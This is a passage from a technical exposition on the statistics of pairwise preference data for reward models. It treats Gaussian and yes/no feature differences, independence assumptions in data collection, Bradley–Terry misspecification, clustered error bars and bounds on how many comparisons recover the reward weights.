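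$$\Delta \;=\; \frac{\Sigma_\Delta w}{w^\top \Sigma_\Delta w}\,(w\cdot\Delta) \;+\; \text{remainder}.$$

The remainder is uncorrelated with the margin and, because the vectors are Gaussian, independent of it. The label depends on Δ only through the margin, so the remainder still averages to zero after we orient each difference as chosen minus rejected. The average chosen-minus-rejected difference is therefore a positive multiple of Σ_Δw, and multiplying it by the inverse of Σ_Δ gives the direction of w. This works for any increasing link. Kallus's methods for unknown links must smooth the labels or rank the comparisons, but this method needs only an average and a matrix inverse, at least for linear rewards.

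#### Correlated responses and different writers

Two responses to one prompt may resemble each other. If each feature of y₁ has correlation ρ with the same feature of y₀, and more generally the cross-covariance is ρΣ, then the covariance of Δ is

Σ + Σ − 2ρΣ = 2(1 − ρ)Σ.

When the features of the two responses have correlation ρ = 0.9, the variance of their difference is a tenth of what it would be under independence, so typical margins are about a third as large. This correlation makes the better response harder to pick because it shrinks the differences that the annotator is supposed to notice, whereas correlation between the annotator's errors makes the choice easier.

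A single ρ is probably too simple, because two answers about South African politics will have nearly the same topic features but may differ a lot in tone. With a general cross-covariance C, the covariance of Δ is 2Σ − C − Cᵀ, which can be close to zero in the topic directions and close to 2Σ in the tone directions.

If different models write y₁ and y₀, the means no longer cancel, and the difference Δ follows N(μ₁ − μ₀, Σ₁ + Σ₀), assuming independence. For example, if the model that writes y₁ gives longer answers, the length coordinate of Δ is positive on average. Shuffling the order within pairs brings the mean back to zero, but half of the differences then centre on m = μ₁ − μ₀ and half on −m. Along m, the distribution has two peaks whenever ‖m‖ exceeds the standard deviation in that direction, so the shuffled differences aren't Gaussian.

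#### Pooling prompts

This holds for one prompt, but a dataset contains thousands. If the same model writes both responses, μ cancels within each pair, so its variation across prompts doesn't matter. But Σ usually varies too. For example, responses to a request for a poem differ from each other far more than answers to "What is the capital of France?" The feature differences pooled across prompts then follow a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances, which isn't Gaussian.

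Suppose that the margins on each prompt are Gaussian with mean zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half. The pooled standard deviation is √5 ≈ 2.24. A single Gaussian with that standard deviation would put 0.27% of margins more than three standard deviations from zero, but the mixture puts 1.3% there. The mixture also has about 1.5 times as many near-ties. So a single Gaussian fitted to the pooled data would underestimate the number of very easy pairs and very hard pairs, even though the margins on each prompt are exactly Gaussian.

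### Yes/no features

Many interpretable features simply record whether a response has some property, such as containing code or declining to answer. Let there be d such features, each present in a response with probability p, independently of the other features and of the other response. Each coordinate of Δ is then

- +1 with probability p(1 − p), when only y₁ has the feature,
- −1 with probability p(1 − p), when only y₀ has it,
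- 0 otherwise.

A feature differs with probability q = 2p(1 − p), so the number of differing features follows a binomial distribution with d trials and success probability q. The net count (the number of features in y₁ minus the number in y₀) is the difference of two independent binomial variables, each with d trials and success probability p, so it has mean 0 and variance 2dp(1 − p).

This model is elementary probability and doesn't seem to be standard in the reward-learning literature. The closest published work is in experimental design. *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes* (Nyarko and Schwabe, 2018) calls the number of attributes on which two options differ the comparison depth. With K attributes, 2ᴷ·C(K, j) ordered pairs have depth j, where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j attributes out of K. If every pair is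 equally likely, the depth is binomial with K trials and probability 1/2. The paper codes the two levels of each attribute as −1 and +1, so the difference on each attribute is −2, 0 or +2, and pairs at depth zero carry no information.

How much a typical pair can teach us depends strongly on p:

| Twenty independent features | Each present in 50% of responses | Each present in 5% of responses |
|---|---|---|
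| Mean number that differ | 10 | 1.9 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Pairs with no difference | about 1 in a million | 14% |
| Pairs with a net count of zero | 12.5% | 31% |
| The same, from a rounded Gaussian | 12.6% | 28% |

In the rare-feature case, 14% of the annotation budget therefore goes on labels that carry no information about w. Pairs with a net count of zero are more useful. If y₁ contains code and y₀ contains a citation, the label helps to compare the weights of those two features.

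#### When the Gaussian approximation works

The margin is a sum of independent terms wⱼΔⱼ, so the central limit theorem makes it approximately Gaussian if many terms contribute and none dominates. One way to check is the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for heavier tails. Here it equals

$$\frac{1/q - 3}{d_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^4},$$

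where d_eff acts as an effective number of features. With twenty equal weights, d_eff is 20 and the excess kurtosis is −0.05 at p = 0.5 and 0.38 at p = 0.05, both small. If one weight is 4 and the other nineteen are 0.25, d_eff drops to 1.2 and the excess kurtosis at p = 0.05 rises to 6.5. The margin is then close to zero on most pairs and close to ±4 on the rest.

The vector Δ isn't Gaussian even when the margin nearly is, because each coordinate still takes only three values. The averaging method for learning w without a link can therefore fail. Suppose that features are so rare that pairs almost never differ in more than one. The average chosen-minus-rejected value for feature j is then proportional to 2F(wⱼ) − 1. Under the logistic link, weights of 4 and 1 give 0.96 and 0.46, so the first feature looks about twice as important as the second, although its weight is four times as large.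 Maximum likelihood with the correct link doesn't have this problem.

#### When features come together

Assuming that the features are independent does not restrict the Gaussian model, because rotating the axes to the eigenvectors of Σ makes the coordinates independent, and the weights rotate with them. The binomial model needs the original features to be independent, because a rotated yes/no feature is no longer yes/no.

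The features often won't be independent. Responses with headings, for example, also tend to have bullet points and bold text. Suppose the twenty features with p = 0.5 come in four groups of five, and a response has either all the features in a group or none. The mean number of differing features is still 10, but the standard deviation rises from 2.2 to 5, and the share of pairs with no difference rises from one in a million to 6%.

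Milder correlation has the same effect to a lesser degree. If any two features have correlation c and p = 0.5, the events "this feature differs" and "that feature differs" have correlation c², and the variance of the count is

d·q(1 − q)·(1 + (d − 1)c²).

With twenty features and c = 0.3, the standard deviation of the count is 3.7. Because c is squared, features that tend to exclude each other also increase it.

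The prompt also creates dependence between the two responses. Suppose that half of all prompts ask for a program, and that 95% of responses to those prompts contain code, compared with 5% of responses to other prompts. Half of all responses then contain code. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, code differs in only 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs, rather than the 50% expected from independent responses with p = 0.5. If all twenty features worked this way, each would be as common as in the table's first column, but the differences would follow the second column, with 14% of pairs showing no difference in any feature.

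### Well-behaved distributions

Learning theorists call learning to predict the sign of w·Δ "learning a halfspace". Their guarantees under difficult label noise require a distribution similar to a Gaussian, though not necessarily Gaussian. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise*, call a distribution well-behaved if it satisfies three conditions with positive constants U, L, R and β. The first two apply to its projection onto every three-dimensional subspace.

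- The density is at most U everywhere.
- The density is at least L at every point within distance R of the origin.
- For any unit vector v, the probability that |v·Δ| is at least t is no more than e^(1−t/β).

The upper limit on the density prevents too many pairs from having margins near zero, where labels are close to coin flips. The lower limit ensures that differences point in every direction, so weights that point the wrong way misorder a noticeable share of pairs. The last condition makes very large differences rare.

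A standard Gaussian qualifies. In three dimensions its density is 0.064 at the origin and 0.039 at distance 1, so we can take U = 0.064, L = 0.038 and R = 1. More generally, every isotropic log-concave distribution qualifies, with constants that don't depend on the dimension. A distribution is isotropic if it has mean zero and identity covariance, and log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave. Without isotropy the constants can be much worse. If a Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.01 in three directions, its density in the subspace they span is about 63,500 at the origin.

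*Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020), an earlier paper on the same problem, states that the conditions hold for "many reasonable continuous distributions". Continuity is essential, so yes/no features always fail the definition. Their differences take finitely many values, so every projection puts positive probability on single points, where no finite U can bound the density. Between those points, the density is zero. Increasing d doesn't help, even though it can make the margin look Gaussian.

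Adding a little continuous noise to each feature technically satisfies the definition, but guarantees that depend on U become nearly useless. At p = 0.05, three coordinates of Δ are all zero 74% of the time. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate of Δ spreads that probability over a tiny region around zero, where the density reaches about 47,000. The weights can still be learnable when the definition isn't met, because Yao and colleagues' bounds for fixed pairs also cover yes/no features.

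Ge and colleagues apply the definition to preference learning, but they impose it, along with isotropy, on the joint vector (φ(x), φ(x′)) of both options' features. Requiring only Δ to be isotropic would be a mild assumption, since one can rescale the differences and let the weights absorb the change. Requiring the joint vector to have the identity matrix as its covariance is stronger, because the two options' features must then be uncorrelated with each other. That rules out any dataset where both responses take their topic from the same prompt, unless one analyzes each prompt separately.

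### Large vocabularies and sparse weights

A list of yes/no features can be very long, for example when there is one for each word in a vocabulary. Yao and colleagues argue that the reward weights are then naturally sparse, because a reader's preference may depend on the presence of a few key words. They assume that at most k of the d weights are nonzero, without knowing which ones. This reduces the number of comparisons needed from roughly d to roughly k log(d/k), up to constant factors.

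Sparse weights are an assumption about w and rare features are an assumption about Δ, and the Gaussian approximation can fail when both hold. If there are 10,000 words, each present in 1% of responses independently, and only ten affect the reward, an average pair differs in 198 words, but only 18% of pairs differ in any of those ten. The other 82% have a margin of zero. The Gaussian approximation fails badly here because the margin depends on only ten words, however many others differ. Yao and colleagues' error measure is an average over all the compared pairs, so in a dataset like this one it can be small partly because most pairs have a margin of zero.

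Sparse autoencoders provide a modern version of such a vocabulary. These are networks trained to rewrite a language model's hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model on a small selection of these features. For judging truthfulness with the model Gemma-2-9b-it, its ten most prominent features include ones automatically labeled "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) divides features by whether their activity is positively or negatively associated with human preferences. One of the positive features responds to privacy and respectful communication.

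An active feature can be weakly or strongly active, so these activations aren't quite binary. For most features, both responses will have an activation of zero, so the distribution of that coordinate of Δ has a large spike at exactly zero and a continuous spread elsewhere. The spike alone violates the conditions for a well-behaved distribution.

### Clusters

Theorists studying DPO often assume that embeddings form clusters. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, use K concepts, such as being risk-averse, each with one cluster of statements that fit the concept and one of statements that don't. The clusters for concept i follow

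N(b + cᵢ, v²I) and N(b − cᵢ, v²I),

where b is a component that all embeddings share, and the concept directions cᵢ are unit vectors at right angles to each other and to b.

These are embeddings of prompts that ask the model whether it would say a given statement, and each response is a single token such as "Yes" or "No". With the rest of the network frozen, training changes the output layer's weights for each token, and the margin is proportional to the change for "Yes" minus the change for "No", multiplied by the prompt's embedding. The prompt's embedding therefore takes the place of Δ, and b doesn't cancel. In longer responses, the embedding changes with each token, so this correspondence no longer holds.

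If two responses to one prompt came independently from such clusters instead, b would cancel. With one concept, Δ would centre on 0 with probability 1/2, and on 2c and −2c with probability 1/4 each. These are the probabilities for the difference in a single yes/no feature with p = 0.5, but with Gaussian noise added. The cluster model lies between the binary and Gaussian models, and v determines which one it resembles.

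Im and Li's theorem requires extremely tight clusters. With 4,096 features, it needs at least 820 samples per cluster and a v of at most 0.0087, which puts the centres of opposing clusters more than 200 standard deviations apart. They checked the geometry on Llama-2-7B, using a dataset with 500 statements on each side of a concept. Embeddings for different concepts shared a large common component, and what remained was nearly orthogonal. This supports the assumptions about b and the cᵢ but isn't evidence that the clusters are Gaussian or that tight.

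Im and Li's later paper replaces the Gaussians with two von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are bell-shaped clusters on the surface of a sphere. This is a natural choice because the embeddings have nearly constant length. Their average cosine similarity with their cluster's mean was 0.96, but again they represent statements rather than differences between responses.

Clusters can also imply a link function. If chosen-minus-rejected differences follow N(m, S), and we shuffle the order within each pair, then Δ comes from N(m, S) when y₁ won and from N(−m, S) when y₀ won. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y₁ won, given Δ, is

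$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2m^\top S^{-1}\Delta}},$$

which is a Bradley–Terry model with weights w = 2S⁻¹m. But Δ itself is then a mixture of two Gaussians. One can't assume that Δ is Gaussian, that the link is logistic, and that chosen-minus-rejected differences are Gaussian too, unless w is zero.

### When only the largest differences count

People comparing two long answers may not weigh every feature. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) assumes that people use only the t features that differ most. The model sets every other coordinate of Δ to zero and applies the logistic link to what is left. With t = d, it is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The assumption is about how labels depend on Δ and does not restrict the distribution of Δ.

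In the worked example, Δ = (1, −0.5, 0) and w = (2, 1, 0.5). If annotators notice only the largest difference, the margin is 2 instead of 1.5, and they choose y₁ 88% of the time instead of 82%.

The motivation comes from a study in which people judged which of two legislative districts was more compact. They chose district A over B 100% of the time, B over C 67% and A over C 70%. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the margin of A over C is the sum of the other two margins, so the last two figures imply that A should beat B only 53% of the time. To explain the discrepancy, Bower and Balzano propose that A's irregular outline stands out against B or C, while B and C look so alike that people comparing them consider every feature.

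The model can produce cycles. Suppose three responses have features A = (2, 1, 0), B = (0, 2, 1) and C = (1, 0, 2), and every weight is 1. All three have a reward of 3, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split on every pair. But if only the largest difference counts, A beats B on the first feature, B beats C on the second and C beats A on the third, each 88% of the time. The true reward is still linear and ranks the responses consistently, but the labels don't reflect it. Margins no longer add up across pairs, so we also can't apply the argument that rich data determine the reward even when the link is unknown.

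Fitting the weights is still logistic regression, with some coordinates of Δ set to zero, so it is no harder than before. The data can determine w only if these reduced differences span the feature space. If a feature never ranks among the t largest differences, its weight cannot be estimated, however much the feature matters to the true reward.

The selection rule also depends on units. Measuring length in words instead of thousands of words makes length the most salient feature of almost any pair, whereas in a Bradley–Terry model, rescaling the weight would offset the change of units. For hidden-layer features, rotating the axes would change which differences count, and it's hard to see why annotators would attend to differences along a neural network's axes in particular. For yes/no features, all differences are the same size, so the rule doesn't determine which features to select when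 more than t differ.

Some recent methods use a language model as a judge to identify which differences stand out. In *DCRM* (2025), the judge names the top three features on which two responses differ, choosing from a list that includes correctness, verbosity and humor. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) lets the judge describe the differences freely, then groups its descriptions into shared features. Each feature is scored +1 if the judge cited it in favour of the first item, −1 if the judge cited it in favour of the second, and 0 if the judge didn't mention it.

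Their model makes salience a matter of probability. If two items' scores on a feature differ by δ, the judge cites it with probability

σ(log(2 cosh δ) + γ),

where σ is the logistic function, log(2 cosh δ) is a smooth version of |δ|, and γ measures how readily the judge mentions that feature. With γ = −2, the judge cites the feature in 21% of pairs with no difference and in 73% of pairs with a difference of 3. If the judge does cite it, the first item wins on that feature with probability σ(δ + β), where β allows for a bias towards the item shown first. A zero here means something different from a zero in the binary model. It is weak evidence that the items are similar on that feature, not proof that they are the same.

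Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 synthetic cover letters and recovered all the features they had planted. Their likelihood treats the verdicts on different features as independent once the scores are known. This assumption seems doubtful for a judge that writes a single short explanation, because mentioning one difference leaves less room for the others.

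## Which independence assumptions the data collection supports

The formula Δ ~ N(0, 2Σ) requires the two responses to a prompt to be independent. Other results about preference data require other kinds of independence, which are easy to confuse with one another. Three of these kinds depend on how developers collect the data.

| Assumption | A procedure that satisfies it | A procedure that breaks it |
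|---|---|---|
| Response independence: given the prompt, y₁ and y₀ are independent | Sample the same model twice, separately | Edit one response to make its rival |
| Chosen–rejected independence: given the prompt, the preferred and the rejected response are independent | Have a strong model write every chosen response and a weak model every rejected one | Edit one response to make its rival, or have an annotator pick the better of two samples |
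| Independence across comparisons | Use a new prompt, new responses and a new annotator each time | Take several pairs from one ranking, or have one annotator label many pairs |

None of these concerns the annotator's errors on the two responses, or whether features tend to occur together.

Maximum likelihood doesn't require the two responses to a prompt to be independent, so Zhu and colleagues let them come from any joint distribution. Independence between the two responses affects the distribution of Δ, and independence across comparisons mostly affects error bars. Independence between the chosen and rejected responses differs from the other two because it implies a Bradley–Terry model without any assumption about how annotators choose.

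### Sampling two responses and labelling them

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes independent draws from the pretrained model as a common way to propose pairs of responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that, given the prompt, both responses come independently from the same distribution. This assumption is plausible for two separate samples from one model, but it fails when one response is an edited copy of the other or when the pair consists of the best and worst of several samples.

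Labelling two independent samples generally makes the chosen and rejected responses dependent. Suppose that half of a model's responses are good, with a reward of 1.5, the other half have a reward of 0, and labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses are good in 25% of pairs. The chosen response is good 65.9% of the time and the rejected one 34.1% of the time, so if they were independent, both would be good in only 22.5% of pairs. The correlation of 0.11 arises because a good response is more likely to be rejected when the other response is also good.

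In fact, if the order within pairs is random, response independence and chosen–rejected independence are almost incompatible. Let p₊ and p₋ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses to a prompt. Under chosen–rejected independence, shuffling the order gives the pair (a, b) with probability ½[p₊(a)p₋(b) + p₋(a)p₊(b)], and each response on its own has distribution ½(p₊ + p₋). Response independence would require the joint probability to equal the product of the two separate ones, but they differ by

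¼[p₊(a) − p₋(a)]·[p₊(b) − p₋(b)].

This is zero for every a and b only if p₊ = p₋, meaning that chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution. Assuming both for shuffled pairs therefore rules out the preferences the model is meant to learn.

### The preference probabilities in a dataset

Pukdee and colleagues start from the distribution P of triplets (x, y⁺, y⁻), each a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses. Their conditional preference distribution gives, for any two responses y and y′ to a prompt x, the share of the triplets pairing them in which y is the chosen response. If W is the probability of a triplet in which y beats y′, and L the probability of one in which y′ beats y, that share is

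ω = W / (W + L).

With W = 6% and L = 1%, the preference probability is 6/7, or about 0.86. The definition doesn't refer to rewards or annotators, so it also applies to synthetic pairs that nobody labelled. We usually can't estimate this probability by counting, because the same two long responses are rarely compared more than once.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that y beats y′ are exp(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). The odds in the data are W/L, so the model fits if and only if W/L can be written as h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for some positive function h. The reward is then log h.

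Chosen–rejected independence guarantees such a ratio. It makes each triplet's probability a product of three factors, one for the prompt, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response:

W = P(x)·p₊(y|x)·p₋(y′|x) and L = P(x)·p₊(y′|x)·p₋(y|x).

In W/L the probability of the prompt cancels, which leaves p₊/p₋ for y divided by p₊/p₋ for y′.

So h = p₊/p₋, and the reward is

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)],

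up to the usual shift for each prompt. For example, suppose that the strong model writes response A 30% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the weak model writes A 10% of the time and B 20% of the time. The rewards are log 3 ≈ 1.10 and log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The margin of 1.79 gives A a probability of 0.86, the same as the 6% and 1% above.

This makes chosen–rejected independence attractive for synthetic data, because developers can enforce it, as Pukdee and colleagues point out. But the resulting reward measures how well a response distinguishes the two generators, which differ in more than quality. If the strong model opens one answer in five with "Certainly!" and the weak model one in a hundred, that opening alone can add log 20 ≈ 3.0 to the reward, more than the gap between A and B. The theorem guarantees that a Bradley–Terry model fits the data, but the model's reward may still not be what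 developers want.

### Why dependence doesn't refute Bradley–Terry

The converse theorem is weaker. If the preference probabilities under P follow a Bradley–Terry model with reward r, it shows only that some triplet distribution Q has the same preference probabilities and satisfies chosen–rejected independence. One such Q draws rejected responses from any distribution μ(y|x) that gives every response positive probability, and independently draws chosen responses with probability proportional to μ(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)). The log-ratio of the chosen to the rejected distribution is then r plus a constant for each prompt, so Q has the same preference probabilities as P.

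But Q needn't be the distribution that produced the data. It can pair responses with quite different frequencies, and each choice of μ gives a different Q. Bradley–Terry preferences therefore imply only that some distribution with independent chosen and rejected responses could have given the same preference probabilities, not that the chosen and rejected responses in the dataset are independent.

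In the two-sample example, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a margin of 1.5 between good and bad responses, even though the chosen and rejected responses are correlated. Logistic regression would recover 1.5 with enough data, but plugging the shares of good responses into the log-ratio formula would give only 1.32, because that formula assumes the chosen and rejected responses are independent.

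Dumoulin and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind for a different purpose. They drew 32,768 pairs of numbers independently and uniformly between −10 and 10, and simulated labels from a Bradley–Terry model whose reward was the log-density of a two-peaked distribution. Such labels make the chosen and rejected numbers dependent, but the fitted reward still closely recovered the two peaks. Their theorem allows any joint distribution that gives every pair a positive chance of being compared.

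Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence between the two responses, such as when the chosen response is an edit of the rejected one, as a sign that Bradley–Terry may be misspecified. Such dependence may be a reason to check, but the theorem doesn't support the inference. If each original is compared only with its own edited copy, no response appears in two different pairs. A flexible enough reward can then match any preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 by assigning zero to every copy and, to each original, the log-odds that it beats its copy. A linear reward could still fail, because a single w must produce all of those log-odds.

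A pattern in the preferences themselves can refute Bradley–Terry. Wills and colleagues use the fact that the model holds exactly when the log-odds of preference add up to zero around every triangle of responses (y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃, y₃ over y₁). Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70% of the time. The ranking is consistent, but under Bradley–Terry the first two preferences would require A to beat C 84% of the time, so no assignment of rewards fits all three preferences. This is true whether the responses were independent samples or edits of each other.

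Dependence and misspecification can still share a cause. Suppose three suppliers build synthetic pairs for the same prompt, which has three possible responses, A, B and C. Each supplier uses its own good generator for the chosen response and its own bad generator for the rejected one. The first supplier's good generator mostly produces A and its bad one mostly B. For the second supplier these responses are B and C, and for the third they are C and A. Each generator produces its most likely response 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Every supplier's data satisfy chosen–rejected independence and fit a Bradley–Terry model. In the pooled data, however, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 80% of the time. Pooling breaks both the independence and the Bradley–Terry form, and recording which supplier made each pair would restore both.

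### What logistic training finds when no reward fits

For a single pair, let ω be the true preference probability and p the one that the reward model predicts. The expected logistic loss is −ω log p − (1 − ω) log(1 − p). Part of this is the entropy of the label, which no reward can change. What remains is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probabilities,

$$\omega\log\frac{\omega}{p} + (1-\omega)\log\frac{1-\omega}{1-p},$$

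which is zero when p = ω and positive otherwise. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that logistic training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences in this divergence, with each pair weighted by its frequency. Dumoulin and colleagues had written the loss in the same form in 2023.

For the three responses with 70% preferences, if all three pairs are equally common, the best fit has A beating B and B beating C 64% of the time, and A beating C 76% of the time. If people compare A with C ten times as often as either other pair, the predictions become 61%, 61% and 71%. The different mix of pairs changes the fitted reward even though people's preferences are the same. For the three suppliers, the best fit gives all responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, which hides a strong pattern in the data.

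If every response has its own free reward, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model also predicts each response's actual number of wins. Pukdee and colleagues use this property to build their test case. They generated 16 items as random 128-dimensional vectors, used them as both prompts and responses, and defined the true reward with a small neural network whose values lie between −1 and 1. In the first setting, the triplets followed the Bradley–Terry model. In the second, the researchers picked groups of three responses and shifted some probability around each cycle, so that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A a little more often than before. This shift leaves each response's total wins and each pair's frequency unchanged. The closest Bradley–Terry reward is therefore still the original one, even though it no longer predicts the preferences correctly.

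| Triplets | Average error in preference probability, model holds | The same, model doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 32,768 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The fitted reward approached the same target in both settings. At 131,072 triplets, its typical error was 0.098 when the model held and 0.073 when it didn't, but five random seeds are too few to establish a difference. So the extra probability error comes from the preferences, not from a worse estimate of the reward. The second column had almost stopped improving by the end, but the third was still falling, so 0.066 is probably somewhat above the true floor.

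The experiment confirms the mechanism, but it tests a mild case because the perturbation leaves the best reward unchanged. A developer who wanted only that reward would lose nothing. Real departures from Bradley–Terry would generally change the reward too, since nothing ensures that their effects cancel out.

### Several pairs from one ranking

Annotators often rank K responses to a prompt instead of comparing two, which gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs from one task. Those pairs aren't independent, because a ranking can't contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If three responses were equally good and each pair were judged independently, a cycle would occur a quarter of the time.

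Zhu and colleagues compare two ways to fit the weights. Both assume the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. In this model, the annotator picks the best response with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks the best of the rest in the same way until all are ranked. One estimator maximizes the likelihood of the whole ranking. The other, which InstructGPT used, splits the ranking into pairs and adds up their logistic losses as if the pairs were independent comparisons.

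Splitting still converges to the right weights, because under Plackett–Luce each pair taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry model. What goes wrong is the error bars. Let G be the gradient of the loss for one ranking, summed over all its pairs, and H the average curvature of that loss. With many rankings, the split estimator has variance

V = H⁻¹ E[GGᵀ] H⁻¹

divided by the number of rankings. Since the gradients are summed before they are multiplied, E[GGᵀ] includes the covariances between pairs from the same ranking. Software that treats all the pairs as independent reports H⁻¹ instead.

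When the responses have nearly equal rewards, V is (K + 1)/3 times H⁻¹, so the split pairs carry as much information as 3/(K + 1) times as many independent pairs. The whole-ranking estimator extracts as much information as 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) independent pairs.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Worth in independent pairs, when split | Worth as a whole ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
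| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

For nine responses, the naive standard errors are too small by a factor of 1.8. Ranking them is still worthwhile if it takes less effort than eleven separate comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the whole-ranking estimator is asymptotically more efficient than the split-pair estimator. In their simulation, which used random three-dimensional features and up to 500 rankings, it also had smaller error, by a wider margin for K = 9 than for K = 4. Their finite-sample bound is worse for the whole ranking, with a factor of K⁴ inside the square root that the split-pair bound lacks, but they suspect that this reflects a loose proof. Both bounds shrink as the number of rankings, rather than the number of pairs, increases.

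However, the whole-ranking estimator depends more heavily on its model than splitting does. Some annotators may work from the bottom, repeatedly discarding the worst remaining response, with each response's chance of being discarded proportional to exp(−r). Each pair then still follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same reward, so splitting still converges to the right weights. But the full ranking no longer follows Plackett–Luce, so the whole-ranking estimator is no longer guaranteed to converge to them. Splitting loses 6% to 12% of the information, which seems reasonable given that it doesn't require knowing how people build a ranking.

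### Many labels from one prompt or one annotator

The same correction works for other groups of comparisons. Clustering by annotator means summing the gradients over all of one annotator's labels before forming GGᵀ, and clustering by prompt means summing over all the labels on one prompt. In both cases, labels in different clusters must be independent, but labels within a cluster can depend on each other in any way.

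Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the version for an average score, such as a win rate or a reward model's accuracy. For n scores sᵢ with mean s̄,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\;\sum_{j\in c,\, j\neq i}(s_i-\bar s)(s_j-\bar s),$$

where SE is the ordinary standard error and c runs over the clusters. If scores in a cluster are uncorrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If they are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation. On DROP, a benchmark that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions were worth about a ninth of their number. On another reading benchmark, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10.

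The number of terms grows with the square of the cluster size. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that when every two scores in a cluster have the same covariance τ², the extra term averages Σ n_c(n_c − 1)τ²/n², where n_c is the size of cluster c. With equal clusters of m labels and correlation ρ, this gives an effective sample size of

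n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

which is the correction for correlated votes on one pair, applied to a different grouping.

If the model is correct and the labels are independent given the pairs, the standard errors for w are valid without clustering, even when ten pairs share a prompt. Clustering by prompt becomes necessary when the reward model misses something about a prompt, so that its errors there go in the same direction, or when the goal is an average over a larger population of prompts from which the dataset is a sample. Dependence between labels from the same annotator is harder to justify ignoring. Each label from a person who likes long answers tends to push the length weight up, and a model with one w for everyone has no separate term for that person's preference.

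In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each compared the same 60 pairs of short stories, one by a reasoning model and one by a model without reasoning training. The resulting 420 overall preferences are therefore clustered by both annotator and pair. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that for two-way choices is close to the correlation between votes on the same pair, was only 0.070. With seven votes per pair, adjusting for this correlation means dividing 420 by about 1 + 6 × 0.070 = 1.42, so the votes are equivalent to about 296 independent votes.

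That accounts only for the pairs, but the annotators' tastes also differed. One preferred the reasoning model's story 80% of the time, and another 36.7%. The study therefore fits a logistic model with a random shift for each pair and another for each annotator. In one comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, GPT-5 won 60.0% of 140 votes, with a 95% interval from 43.4% to 77.5%. If those votes had been independent, the interval would have run from about 52% to 68%, and GPT-5's lead would have been statistically significant. The reported interval is as wide as one from about 32 independent votes.

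Showing the same seven annotators more stories would increase the effective sample size by less and less, because it approaches the number of annotators divided by the within-annotator correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size could never exceed 70.

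## How many comparisons recover the reward weights

Suppose that the reward is linear, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the labels are independent once the pairs are fixed. The fitted weights then approach the true ones at a rate that depends on the number of features, the difference covariance Σ_Δ and the size of the margins. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that combines these three quantities, and their proof shows where each one enters.

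### The error bound

Let e = ŵ − w be the error in the fitted weights. On pair i it causes a margin error of e·Δᵢ, so a natural measure of the total error is the root-mean-square margin error over the dataset,

‖e‖_Σ = √(eᵀΣ_Δe).

The proof weighs how sharply the loss curves against how far the random labels tilt it at the true weights. For the curvature, take the matrix of second derivatives of the logistic loss at some weights u,

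$$H(u) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F'(u\cdot\Delta_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top,$$

where F′ = F(1 − F) is the slope of the link. If no margin can exceed M in size, every slope is at least

γ = F′(M) = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)),

and therefore vᵀHv ≥ γ·vᵀΣ_Δv for every direction v.

For the tilt, let pᵢ be the true probability that the annotator prefers y₁ in pair i. Define the surprise zᵢ as 1 − pᵢ if they do and −pᵢ if they don't. The gradient at the true weights is g = −(1/n)Σ zᵢΔᵢ. Each surprise averages zero and has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/4, so

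$$\mathbb{E}\big[g^\top\Sigma_\Delta^{-1}g\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{4n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i^\top\Sigma_\Delta^{-1}\Delta_i \;=\; \frac{d}{4n}.$$

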